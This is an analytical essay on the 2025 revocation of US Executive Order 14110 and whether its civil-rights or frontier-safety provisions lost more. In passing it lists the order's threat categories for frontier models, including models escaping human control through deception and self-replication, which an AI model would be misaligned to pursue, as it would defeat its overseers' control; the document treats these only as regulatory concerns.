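# The revocation of Executive Order 14110 and what became of its civil-rights and frontier-safety provisions

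## What the order contained and how it was revoked

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Scientific American put its length at nearly 20,000 words and described it as the farthest-reaching official AI policy the United States had yet had. The order included protections against discrimination by automated systems, set rules for the federal government's own use of AI, and required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. It gave something to each of several groups with quite different concerns about AI. Which of them lost more when it was revoked, and whether combining their causes in one order made it easier to revoke, depends first on what the order required anyone to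 do.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president. No statute gives a general definition of the term. *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Richards 2021), traces an order's legal force to either the president's own constitutional powers or a power that Congress has delegated to him. An order with neither source of authority has no legal effect, and the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills on that ground in 1952.

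Most executive orders direct people who work for the president, for example by telling the Attorney General to hold a meeting or write a report. The president needs a statute to tell a landlord how to screen tenants or a software company what to disclose. For the frontier-model provisions, Biden cited the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Richards uses the same act as his example of delegated power, because Trump had relied on it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. Biden used it to get information from companies rather than to maintain production.

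Other legal instruments differ in who makes them, whom they bind and how hard they are to undo. Congress passes statutes, which stay in force until Congress changes them or a court strikes them down. Agencies issue regulations using power that statutes give them. *Guidance Documents*, a bulletin from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), explains that an agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments before it issues a regulation, which then binds the public with the force of law. Repealing a regulation generally requires the same procedure.

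Agencies can issue guidance without that procedure. They use it to tell the public how they read the law or plan to use their discretion, but it lacks the force of law. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) records critics' complaint that agencies use guidance to bind people in practice without proper accountability. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), by contrast, uses memoranda to give federal agencies instructions they must follow. These memoranda affect private companies only indirectly, for instance through the terms that agencies write into contracts.

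A valid executive order has the force of law, but a later president can revoke it by signing another order, without consulting Congress or the courts, unless Congress has written the policy into statute. Richards gives the example of a rule about union notices in federal contracts, which George H. W. Bush issued in 1992 and Bill Clinton revoked in 1993. George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in 2009. Biden's officials knew that a successor could revoke their order too. On the day he signed it, Biden called on Congress to act, and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, hoped to have AI legislation ready within months, according to BusinessLive's *Joe Biden signs executive order aimed at curbing AI risks* (2023). Congress never wrote the order into statute.

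### The principles and the reporting duty

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) opens with eight principles. AI must be safe and secure, and the government should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance equity and civil rights, protect consumers, protect privacy and civil liberties, manage the risks of its own use of AI, and lead abroad. The principles guided agencies "as appropriate" and created no duties for anyone outside government. A closing clause, standard in such documents, says the order gives nobody a right enforceable in court, so a tenant wrongly rejected by an algorithm could sue under the Fair Housing Act but not under the order.

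Section 4.2 affected private business most directly. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was trained on broad data, and worked across many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to block the dangerous uses.

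Such a company had to report, on an ongoing basis, its current and planned training work and the security around it. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters, which a thief could use to run the model) and how it protected them. Finally, it had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for this testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication. A company that ran no such tests during that period had no results to report. Section 4.2 did not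 create a licence or give any official the power to hold back a release.

A definition that turns on dangerous capability is awkward to apply to a model that does not exist yet. The order's interim trigger was computing power, which a developer knows in advance. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered:

- any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic);
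- any model that developers trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

The cluster rule required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed the machines to report their location and total computing power, whether or not they built models. The model thresholds count total operations, while the cluster threshold measures operations per second. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would therefore need about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of that maximum. The same cluster would pass the biological threshold in about 17 minutes, which reflects the drafters' greater caution about models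 of genes and proteins.

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Biden based this provision on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### The civil-rights directives

Section 7, "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", is structured differently. It consists of assignments to officials, some of whom "shall" act while others are only "encouraged" to.

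| Area | Official or agency | Verb | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Attorney General | shall | Support agencies in enforcing existing civil-rights law on AI; have the Civil Rights Division convene the heads of federal civil-rights offices within 90 days |
| Criminal justice | Attorney General | shall | Report to the president within 365 days on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance, crime forecasting, prisons and forensics, and recommend safeguards and limits |
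| Criminal justice | Attorney General | shall consider | Guidance and training for state and local investigators and prosecutors |
| Public benefits | Agencies generally | shall | Use their civil-rights offices and authorities to prevent and address discrimination in federal programmes |
| Public benefits | Health and Human Services | shall | Publish a plan within 180 days on automated systems in state and local benefits, covering notice, checks for unjust denials, and appeals to a human |
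| Public benefits | Agriculture | shall | Issue guidance within 180 days to administrators of its benefit programmes, including on audits and human review |
| Hiring | Labor | shall | Publish guidance within 365 days for federal contractors on non-discrimination in AI-assisted hiring |
| Housing and credit | Housing and Urban Development | shall | Issue guidance within 180 days on tenant screening and on the advertising of housing and credit |
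| Housing and credit | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | encouraged | Issue guidance on the same subjects |
| Housing and credit | Federal Housing Finance Agency; Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | encouraged to consider | Require the firms they regulate to check underwriting models and automated appraisals for bias |
| Disability | Access Board, which sets federal accessibility standards | encouraged | Seek public views and issue recommendations on biometric data such as gaze and gait |

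The order uses the softer verb because its definition of "agency" leaves out the independent regulatory agencies, which Congress set up to work at some distance from the president. These include the regulators of consumer finance and mortgage markets, so Biden could only encourage them. As a result, the one passage in section 7 that contemplated new requirements on private lenders has the section's weakest verb, further qualified by "as they deem appropriate" and "where possible". The directives that use "shall" required an official to convene, consult, report or publish, but none ordered a regulation. The directive on discrimination in federal programmes also had an exception for agencies' civil and criminal enforcement authorities.

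### The instruction to OMB

Section 10 gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance to agencies on their own use of AI. The guidance had to require each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer, and the larger ones to set up a governance board and write an AI strategy. It also had to identify uses of AI that agencies should presume to affect people's rights or safety, and set minimum risk-management practices for uses that did. Where appropriate, these practices were to include public consultation, checks on data quality, notice to the people affected, continuous monitoring, human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions, and assessing and mitigating "disparate impacts". Under the disparate-impact doctrine in discrimination law, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even when nobody intended the harm.

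OMB also had to recommend how agencies should test AI they bought from vendors, and it had to require public reporting on compliance. None of this applied to military and intelligence systems, which Biden left to a separate national security memorandum. Section 10 also discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI and told them to give staff access with safeguards in place.

The resulting OMB memoranda, M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it, applied to federal agencies, which together were a very large user of AI. Private employers, banks and landlords were not bound by the memoranda, and section 7 addressed their conduct mostly through guidance.

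### Where the strands met

The three strands shared some terms and mechanisms. The order defined red-teaming as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behaviour, and risks of misuse, so tests for racial bias and tests for help with bioweapons both counted as red-teaming. The definition of a dual-use foundation model, which determined who had to report, included the evasion of human control, a concern from the literature on advanced AI. OMB's minimum practices were to draw on both the earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles with a strong civil-rights emphasis, and NIST's earlier AI Risk Management Framework, a general technical guide. Section 7 tied its work on public benefits to the OMB guidance under section 10.

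The order's civil-rights and frontier-safety provisions overlapped less in the operative clauses than in the definitions. The order defined red-teaming to include testing for discrimination, but the interim list of test results that developers had to report to the government did not mention it. A company could therefore meet its interim duty without reporting how its model treated different racial groups.

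The term "safety" helped link the order's varied provisions. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* interprets the order as the product of several communities that understood the term differently, with concerns ranging from civil rights and labour disruption to biosecurity. Vice President Kamala Harris explicitly combined these concerns two days after the signing, in remarks that coincided with Britain's AI Safety Summit. She called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats against individuals and vulnerable groups. This did not satisfy everyone concerned about present harms. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, observed that her speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI", even though it also addressed current harms.

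### The two constituencies

Civil-rights advocates here are groups and scholars concerned mainly with discrimination, surveillance and unfair automated decisions that affect people now. Frontier-safety advocates are concerned mainly with severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models) through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Roytburg and Miller find a similar division in research, where "ethics" and "safety" have developed in relative isolation, with different methods and institutions. In the Lawfare essay *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Toner and Arnold associate the ethicists' themes with the contemporary left and place many safety advocates closer to techno-libertarians or Washington's national-security hawks.

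The line between civil-rights and frontier-safety advocates is blurry. *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, calls the division a false binary between overlapping communities, and some reactions to the order support that view. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, invoked the "existential threat" of AI and praised the order's standards on discrimination in the same statement. Still, mostly different organisations lobbied for the order's civil-rights and frontier-safety provisions, and they got different things from it.

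Civil-rights advocates had asked for much of what the order gave them. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, had written to the White House earlier in 2023 to call for civil-rights measures in the order. In October The Washington Times (2023) reported that Senator Edward Markey had led a group of 16 Democrats in Congress in asking Biden to turn the non-binding AI Bill of Rights into federal policy. Section 10 did roughly that for the government's own systems. In *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023), the Leadership Conference's president, Maya Wiley, welcomed the order but asked Congress for a civil-rights law that would cover unintentional harms to groups.

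These groups objected most to the order's gaps on policing and national security. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, praised its approach to discrimination in government programmes but objected that it left surveillance, immigration and border systems to a later memorandum and responded to police use of AI with only a report and an interagency process. Cody Venzke, an ACLU lawyer, complained that the order did not address whether AI should be used in a given setting at all. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law similarly saw useful safeguards in housing, labour, healthcare and benefits, but thought the order did too little about discriminatory facial recognition by police.

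Frontier-safety advocates gained something narrower but compulsory, a requirement that the companies whose models worried them report information to the government. Supporting provisions called for NIST guidelines for red-teaming, Energy Department tools to evaluate whether models could help produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and a plan to make federal research grants conditional on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Few of these advocates thought it was enough. The compilation *Reactions to the Executive Order* described their mood as "cautious optimism" and considered the reporting requirements very mild, since they fell on a few giant companies. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, said that the United States was already far behind Europe and called for "laws with teeth".

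The White House (2023) advertised the order's broad support with a page of endorsements from members of Congress, executives at Microsoft and Alphabet, the AFL-CIO and other unions, and civil-rights groups. None came from an organisation devoted mainly to catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The closest was perhaps the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 in response to atomic energy, but its chief executive said in his endorsement that he did not think AI was an existential threat of that kind. The endorsements suggest that the civil-rights strand was more visible in the order's public coalition than the frontier-safety strand, even though section 4.2 made the firmer demand on industry.

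### The revocation

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which he signed on the day of his inauguration. Its second section lists the Biden directives it revokes, which total 78 according to a later White House order, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Order 14110 is the 59th, item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The words "artificial intelligence" appear in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) only in the title of Biden's order. The opening paragraph attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and the administration made its specific case against the AI order elsewhere.

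The list also included some of the orders on which the civil-rights provisions relied. Section 7 had invoked Biden's 2023 order on racial equity (14091) and his 2022 order on policing (14074), and Trump revoked both along with Order 14110. Section 4.2 relied on two statutes, which no president can revoke, and a series of orders on foreign cyberattacks, which the list did not include. Section 10 lost part of its basis with Order 14091, but it had also drawn on Order 13960, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government that Trump himself had signed.

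Revoking an executive order ends the president's instructions but does not by itself withdraw the guidance, memoranda and reports that agencies have already issued under it. Order 14148 required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review every federal action that followed from any of the 78 revoked documents, and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate. It also required the national security adviser to review Biden's national security memoranda separately, including the one on AI that Order 14110 had commissioned.

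Three days later, on 23 January, Trump signed an order specifically about AI, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Order 14148 had already revoked Order 14110, but many accounts credit Order 14179 with the repeal. The mistake is understandable, because the purpose clause of Order 14179, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), reads "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". However, none of its operative sections revokes Order 14110, and section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". The editorial note to the United States Code, which Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reproduces, attributes the revocation to section 2(ggg) of Order 14148, and NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the agency's website, dates it to 20 January.

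Order 14179 directed Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's Order 14110. They were to identify any actions that were inconsistent with, or might obstruct, a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, or propose to do so, within the limits of existing law. The order also gave the White House 180 days to produce an AI action plan.

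Trump singled out only two products of Order 14110, the memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18. He gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise them "as necessary" to fit the new policy, which left room to keep parts of them. He ordered an immediate review of the anti-discrimination guidance and the frontier-model reports but set no deadline for finishing it.

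## The case that civil-rights protection lost far more

Some civil-rights advocates think the revocation began a much larger defeat than frontier-safety advocates suffered. They argue that the administration could keep testing powerful models for national security, which it valued, but had labelled anti-discrimination work ideological bias. It then attacked the legal doctrine that lets people challenge discriminatory algorithms, and left algorithmic discrimination out of its later plans. The people harmed often do not know that software was used to decide against them, so they cannot make up for the missing safeguards by complaining or suing.

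### Who makes the comparison

Few of the people who regret losing the civil-rights provisions compare them with the frontier-safety ones. The clearest comparison is in the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a response to the AI order that Trump signed in June 2026. The foundation objected that he had routed federal policy "entirely through national security, cybersecurity, and innovation", without mentioning civil rights. It did not object to the security measures themselves, since cyberattacks on hospitals and community banks hurt Black communities along with everyone else.

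Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, also compares the two agendas, and she dates the problem to before the revocation. Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, attended the November 2023 workshop at which NIST began setting up the US AI Safety Institute, a new body for testing advanced models. NIST had proposed a working group on "Society and Technology". Oduro asked NIST to consider bias and discrimination in all the groups, but NIST turned the proposed group into one on "Safety & Security". The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Ensuring "AI safety" into the future begins with how we address algorithmic* (2024), a joint letter to the Commerce Secretary, also urged NIST to keep "the entire range of algorithmic harms" within its idea of safety. One renamed working group is weak evidence of a trend, but the change came when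 the White House favoured both agendas. If Oduro is right, the revocation sped up a displacement of civil-rights concerns that had already begun.

Most other critics describe a loss without saying whether civil rights or frontier safety lost more. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, gives the fullest account in the Howard Law Journal (2026). He goes through the civil-rights provisions that Trump cancelled and the guidance that agencies then withdrew, and argues that these reversals belong to a wider programme of ethnonationalism, an ideology that ties national belonging to shared ancestry, culture and language. He focuses on race and ethnicity and does not compare these losses with those in frontier safety. Akselrod and Venzke wrote for the ACLU that the administration had "begun to demolish the foundations" of safe and responsible AI, which could refer to both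 civil rights and frontier safety.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2025), condemned the removal of "basic safety and transparency requirements." Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office who helped shape Biden's rights-based approach, also raised safety. In the Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, she first asked whether it was too much to expect developers to be open about safety testing. She also told the Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety in attempt to diverge* (2025), that Trump was less supportive of civil rights and of safety in advanced systems. These statements are good evidence that civil-rights advocates lost a great deal, but they offer little evidence about whether frontier-safety advocates lost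 less.

### Security and ideology

The AI Safety Institute survived the order's revocation. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, as Oduro describes, focused it more on national security and American competitiveness. Earlier that year, Britain had turned its own AI Safety Institute into an AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The British case suggests that a security mandate may displace work on discrimination even without a campaign against "woke AI".

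People who studied discrimination could not rebrand so easily. In March 2025 NIST revised its agreement with the institute's research partners. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that the revision removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of partners and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The deletion of "AI safety" counts against the claim of unequal loss, because officials dropped the safety and fairness terms together. But a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack is much the same test when it is called security work. Researchers who measure racial disparities have no such alternative when officials treat attempts to correct those disparities as the bias to be reduced.

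This hostility was new. In 2020, as Overton points out in the Howard Law Journal, Trump signed a law directing OMB to advise agencies on mitigating "any discriminatory impact or bias" in their AI. In July 2025 he signed Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in which he called diversity, equity and inclusion an "existential threat" to trustworthy AI. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer responded for the Leadership Conference (2025) that there is "no such thing as woke AI", and that some AI discriminates while some "actually works for real people".

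Genevieve Smith, who researches responsible AI at Berkeley, makes the same argument with measurements. She and her colleagues tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Smith reports that when users wrote in something other than standard American or British English, the model's comprehension was 9% lower and its replies were 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension. These are product faults regardless of one's politics. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Smith (2026) agreed with David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that the Google image generator he often cited for producing a Black George Washington was a bad intervention. She contrasted it with a hospital algorithm that underestimated how much care Black patients needed because it predicted spending rather than illness. When researchers stopped using cost as a stand-in for need,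 the racial bias disappeared.

The Federation of American Scientists found the same imbalance in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The federation welcomed the plan's passages on understanding and controlling models and on managing national-security risks, but objected to the deletion of diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

Fortune (2025) judged that Silicon Valley's accelerationists had "almost entirely displaced" both specialists in algorithmic fairness and researchers worried about existential risk, and that, if anything, the fairness specialists might keep some influence at the margins. The claim that civil-rights protection lost more became stronger in 2026, when frontier testing returned to the agenda and Trump signed an order on AI oversight, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks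 later* (2026). Even then, calling frontier testing a security matter saved only part of the frontier-safety agenda. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described a policy that centred on cybersecurity and national security, depended on developers' voluntary cooperation, and was not much concerned with AI safety more broadly.

### The doctrine beneath the order

Disparate impact matters more for algorithms than for most human decisions. Chiraag Bains, in *When Machines Discriminate*, a report for the Leadership Conference, explains that few developers set out to discriminate, and that the data and design of their systems are often secret or too complex to interpret. A rejected applicant who had to prove intent would therefore usually fail. In a disparate-impact case, she starts by showing a substantial disparity between groups. If the company answers that the practice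 serves a business necessity, she can still win by identifying a less discriminatory way to serve the same purpose. The rule also gives developers a reason to look for disparities before anyone sues. In The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), more than two dozen organisations called intentional discrimination by an AI system "nearly impossible to prove" and warned that, without the rule, companies would have a perverse incentive to stay ignorant of what their systems do.

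Since April 2025, when Trump ordered agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as possible, the damage has extended well beyond the provisions of Order 14110. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, explain that OMB's current memorandum still requires agencies to mitigate unlawful discrimination, but Trump has separately told the government not to treat disparate impact as unlawful discrimination. An agency could follow both instructions without ever checking whether its fraud detector wrongly flags one racial group more often than another.

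Frontier-safety advocates had no comparable body of law to lose. Some of the civil-rights losses are also harder to reverse. A later president could try to restore the reporting duty with another order, but an agency that has repealed a civil-rights regulation would normally need a new rulemaking to bring it back.

The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order*, a chapter of the same report by Bains, concedes that Trump's attack on disparate impact "does not change the law". Federal statutes still prohibit it in employment, housing and lending, and state attorneys general and private parties can enforce them. By contrast, nobody outside the federal government could enforce the frontier reporting duty, before or after January 2025.

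### What the later plans left out

Overton found that the Action Plan mentions bias only in the sense of "ideological bias". The ACLU called the plan "a dangerous step backward" for civil rights and civil liberties. The legislative framework of March 2026 also omits algorithmic discrimination, as Smith noted, and so does the June 2026 order that the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation criticised.

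The administration did more than stay silent about Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. In December 2025 Trump signed Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered onerous. He gave Colorado's law as an example, saying it might force models "to produce false results". Overton replies in the Howard Law Journal that the law requires reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination and does not require false results. Trump also wanted the Federal Trade Commission to use its power over deceptive business practices against such laws. In Tech Policy Press' *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights*, Leah Frazier called it illogical to suppose that a company must deceive consumers to obey anti-discrimination law. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations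 Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States*, Janai Nelson, president of the Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, called sacrificing civil rights to promote AI "deeply misguided and potentially unlawful".

The omission is not total, though some advocates describe a complete erasure. Friedler and Selbst found that OMB had kept testing, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals for the government's own high-impact AI. It dropped the duties to promote equity beyond existing law and to notify individuals.

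### Decisions that people cannot see

The loss of notice matters because civil-rights law relies heavily on the injured person coming forward. Someone who loses a benefit because software flagged her for fraud may know only that the payments stopped. Akselrod and Venzke describe employers passing over people whom an AI system ranked below equally qualified rivals, and agencies cutting benefits after automated systems made mistaken findings. In the hospital case, correcting the algorithm would have nearly tripled the share of Black patients who received extra help. No patient could have found the fault from her own treatment, because seeing it required records for many patients.

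When the government stops requiring checks, there may be nobody else in a position to notice discrimination. This is a good argument that the lost safeguards were valuable, but a weaker one about the effect of the revocation. Biden's order never gave job applicants or tenants a right to learn that a private company had used an algorithm. Smith's other main example is of lenders whose apps gave women fewer and smaller loans, although women repaid better. It comes from low- and middle-income countries, where the order did not apply.

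### The objection that it was only guidance

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the revocation itself took much from civil-rights advocates. By January 2025 officials had largely finished the reports and guidance that made up most of section 7. Alexandra Reeve Givens, chief executive of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said in an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." She added that companies and state governments were still using the reports. Overton acknowledges that the order was not legislation, and even the ACLU's lawyers called Biden's protections "modest measures". By contrast, the requirement that developers share safety information was in effect until Trump revoked it.

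On this view, guidance changes what people do even when nobody can sue over it. An employer who buys a tool to score video interviews may assume that any discrimination is the vendor's problem. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had told employers that they could be liable themselves and urged them to audit such tools. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had reminded lenders that, however complex the algorithm, they must give rejected borrowers "specific and accurate" reasons, which those borrowers could then contest. Compliance staff use documents like these to decide what to test and what to demand from suppliers. In MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*, Givens said that agencies had spent significant time on guidance that helped each sector adopt AI "while respecting people's rights and safety".

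The reply is persuasive about how guidance works, but less so about how much protection the revocation removed. The EEOC document dates from May 2023 and the lending circular from 2022, so neither came from Order 14110, and a new administration could have withdrawn both even if Biden had never signed it. The Labor Department's guide for federal contractors did come from the order. After the guide disappeared, according to the Howard Law Journal, the law firm Mintz advised contractors to keep testing their AI tools for bias. If most employers took such advice, the guidance had already achieved much of its purpose, and the statutes behind it still gave employers a reason to test.

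### What evidence would decide it

The most useful evidence would be figures on how often employers and landlords test their screening tools. If they have tested less since early 2025, especially in states without their own AI laws, then the guidance mattered and its withdrawal did real harm. Steady rates of testing would suggest that statutes and lawsuits were the main influence all along. Within government, one could find out how many of the 351 AI uses that agencies listed in 2024 as affecting rights or safety are still checked for disparities between groups.

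If private plaintiffs win disparate-impact cases over algorithms, that would show the doctrine can survive without federal enforcers. A ruling that federal law overrides statutes like Colorado's would remove much of the civil-rights protection that remains. If the government's testing stays voluntary and concentrates on hacking, frontier-safety advocates have saved much less than the foundation's and Oduro's comparisons imply.

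## The case that frontier safety lost as much, or more

Two arguments challenge the idea that civil-rights advocates were the main losers. The first is that both groups lost equally to a deregulatory programme that had no place for either. Its supporters point to what officials said and deleted after January 2025. The second, based on what the order had required before then, is that frontier-safety advocates lost more because Trump ended the only part that directly required anything of private developers. Neither argument seems to have a prominent advocate who sets out the full comparison, so both have to be pieced together from people who were mostly making other points.

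### One programme against both

Many early reactions implied, without arguing for it, that frontier safety and civil rights had lost equally. In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, a Lawfare note from the day after the revocation, Kevin Frazier (2025) treated the reporting duty on large AI companies and the safeguards on agencies' own use of AI as parts of the same effort to reduce risk. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios reported that the AI Safety Institute's staff had not been invited to the summit.

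Hostility to frontier regulation predated the second Trump administration and came from both parties. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recalls that leading Democrats in Congress had criticised a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harm from AI as bad for innovation. The state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. This supports the idea of a broad turn against AI rules, but it also means frontier-safety advocates were already losing arguments while Biden's order was in force.

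### The research consortium's agreement

The best evidence that frontier safety lost as much as civil rights is the cooperative research and development agreement that each member of a NIST consortium signed. In late 2023, NIST invited companies, universities and other organisations "interested in AI safety" to join the consortium, which would help the AI Safety Institute work out how to measure and test AI. NIST said the consortium's purpose was to enable "safe and trustworthy AI".

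Smith, citing a report in Wired, writes that the agreement encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs. The March 2025 revision replaced that aim with reducing "ideological bias", for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness. It also deleted three terms, "AI safety", which frontier-safety advocates would recognise as their own; "AI fairness", which civil-rights advocates would recognise as theirs; and "responsible AI", which people in both groups use. The administration did not need to delete all three if it wanted only to suppress work on discrimination.

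In May 2026 NIST took "safety" out of the consortium's name as well, calling it the NIST AI Consortium, and required existing members to sign an amendment. It attributed the change partly to Trump's order of 23 January 2025 and to the AI Action Plan. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* give the exact sentences members may use in public to describe their participation, which refer to "innovative and secure" AI. Members may repost NIST's announcements but may not add their own statements about the consortium, and NIST asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance.

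| | 2023 | March 2025 | May 2026 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute Consortium | Unchanged | NIST AI Consortium |
| Stated aim | "Safe and trustworthy AI" | "Human flourishing and economic competitiveness" | "Innovative and secure development and use of AI" |
| Work on bias | Identify bias and discrimination in model outputs | Reduce "ideological bias" | A task group on "bias effects" and other limitations of generative AI |

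The wording moved away from both agendas, but the two fare less evenly in the consortium's planned work. NIST announced six task groups. Four deal with general methods: drafting standards for testing, annotating risks, improving evaluations, and writing templates to document AI systems. Another has "bias effects" in its name, but it works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on making language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. NIST's description covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, but does not mention discrimination. The sixth revives an earlier group on chemical and biological security, an area of risk from frontier models that Biden's order had singled out.

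Frontier-safety advocates therefore got one of their subjects back by name, while civil-rights advocates got none. The group on annotating risks might still study discrimination, since its remit covers the "risks and impacts" of AI generally. No group is explicitly assigned to study models that deceive people or escape their control. The revival of the chemical and biological group also implies that its work had lapsed, even though the administration could easily have justified continuing it on national security grounds.

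It is hard to tell how much any of this changed in practice. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. NIST expected activity to resume "in earnest" only in August 2026. The agreement is good evidence of which words officials wanted to avoid, but it doesn't show that either group lost a working research programme. The March 2025 revision dropped safety as a named skill, whereas it replaced the search for discrimination with a different idea of what bias is.

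### Nelson's argument that regulation moved

Alondra Nelson doubts that the programme was deregulatory at all. In *The mirage of AI deregulation* (Science, 2026), she accepts that Trump rescinded Biden's AI safety policies but calls his approach one of the most interventionist towards technology in a generation. At Data & Society's online event *One Year Later* (2026), she said the government had "stepped sideways". It had bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel, used trade policy and export controls to shape supply chains, restricted visas for people who might be AI researchers, chosen which research to fund, and tried to stop the states from making their own AI rules.

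She objects that these methods lack the public notice, comment period and court review that come with a formal regulation. A president can negotiate a share in a company in private. On this account, both groups lost a way to influence decisions, whatever happened to the particular policies they cared about. The frontier reporting duty fits this argument well. Biden had created it by executive order, but the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in September 2024 and asked for public comment, and frontier-safety advocates could have used that process to ask for more.

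Nelson's examples point towards civil rights and consumer protection, and she does not claim that the losses were equal. She describes three regulators as shut down or constrained: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which was looking at fraudulent claims about AI; the Federal Trade Commission, which was watching for monopoly; and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which dealt with AI in hiring. None of them dealt with frontier safety. She also goes too far in saying that the newer methods involve no judicial review. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the administration labelled the AI company Anthropic a national security threat after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and that by May 2026 the company was contesting that label in court.

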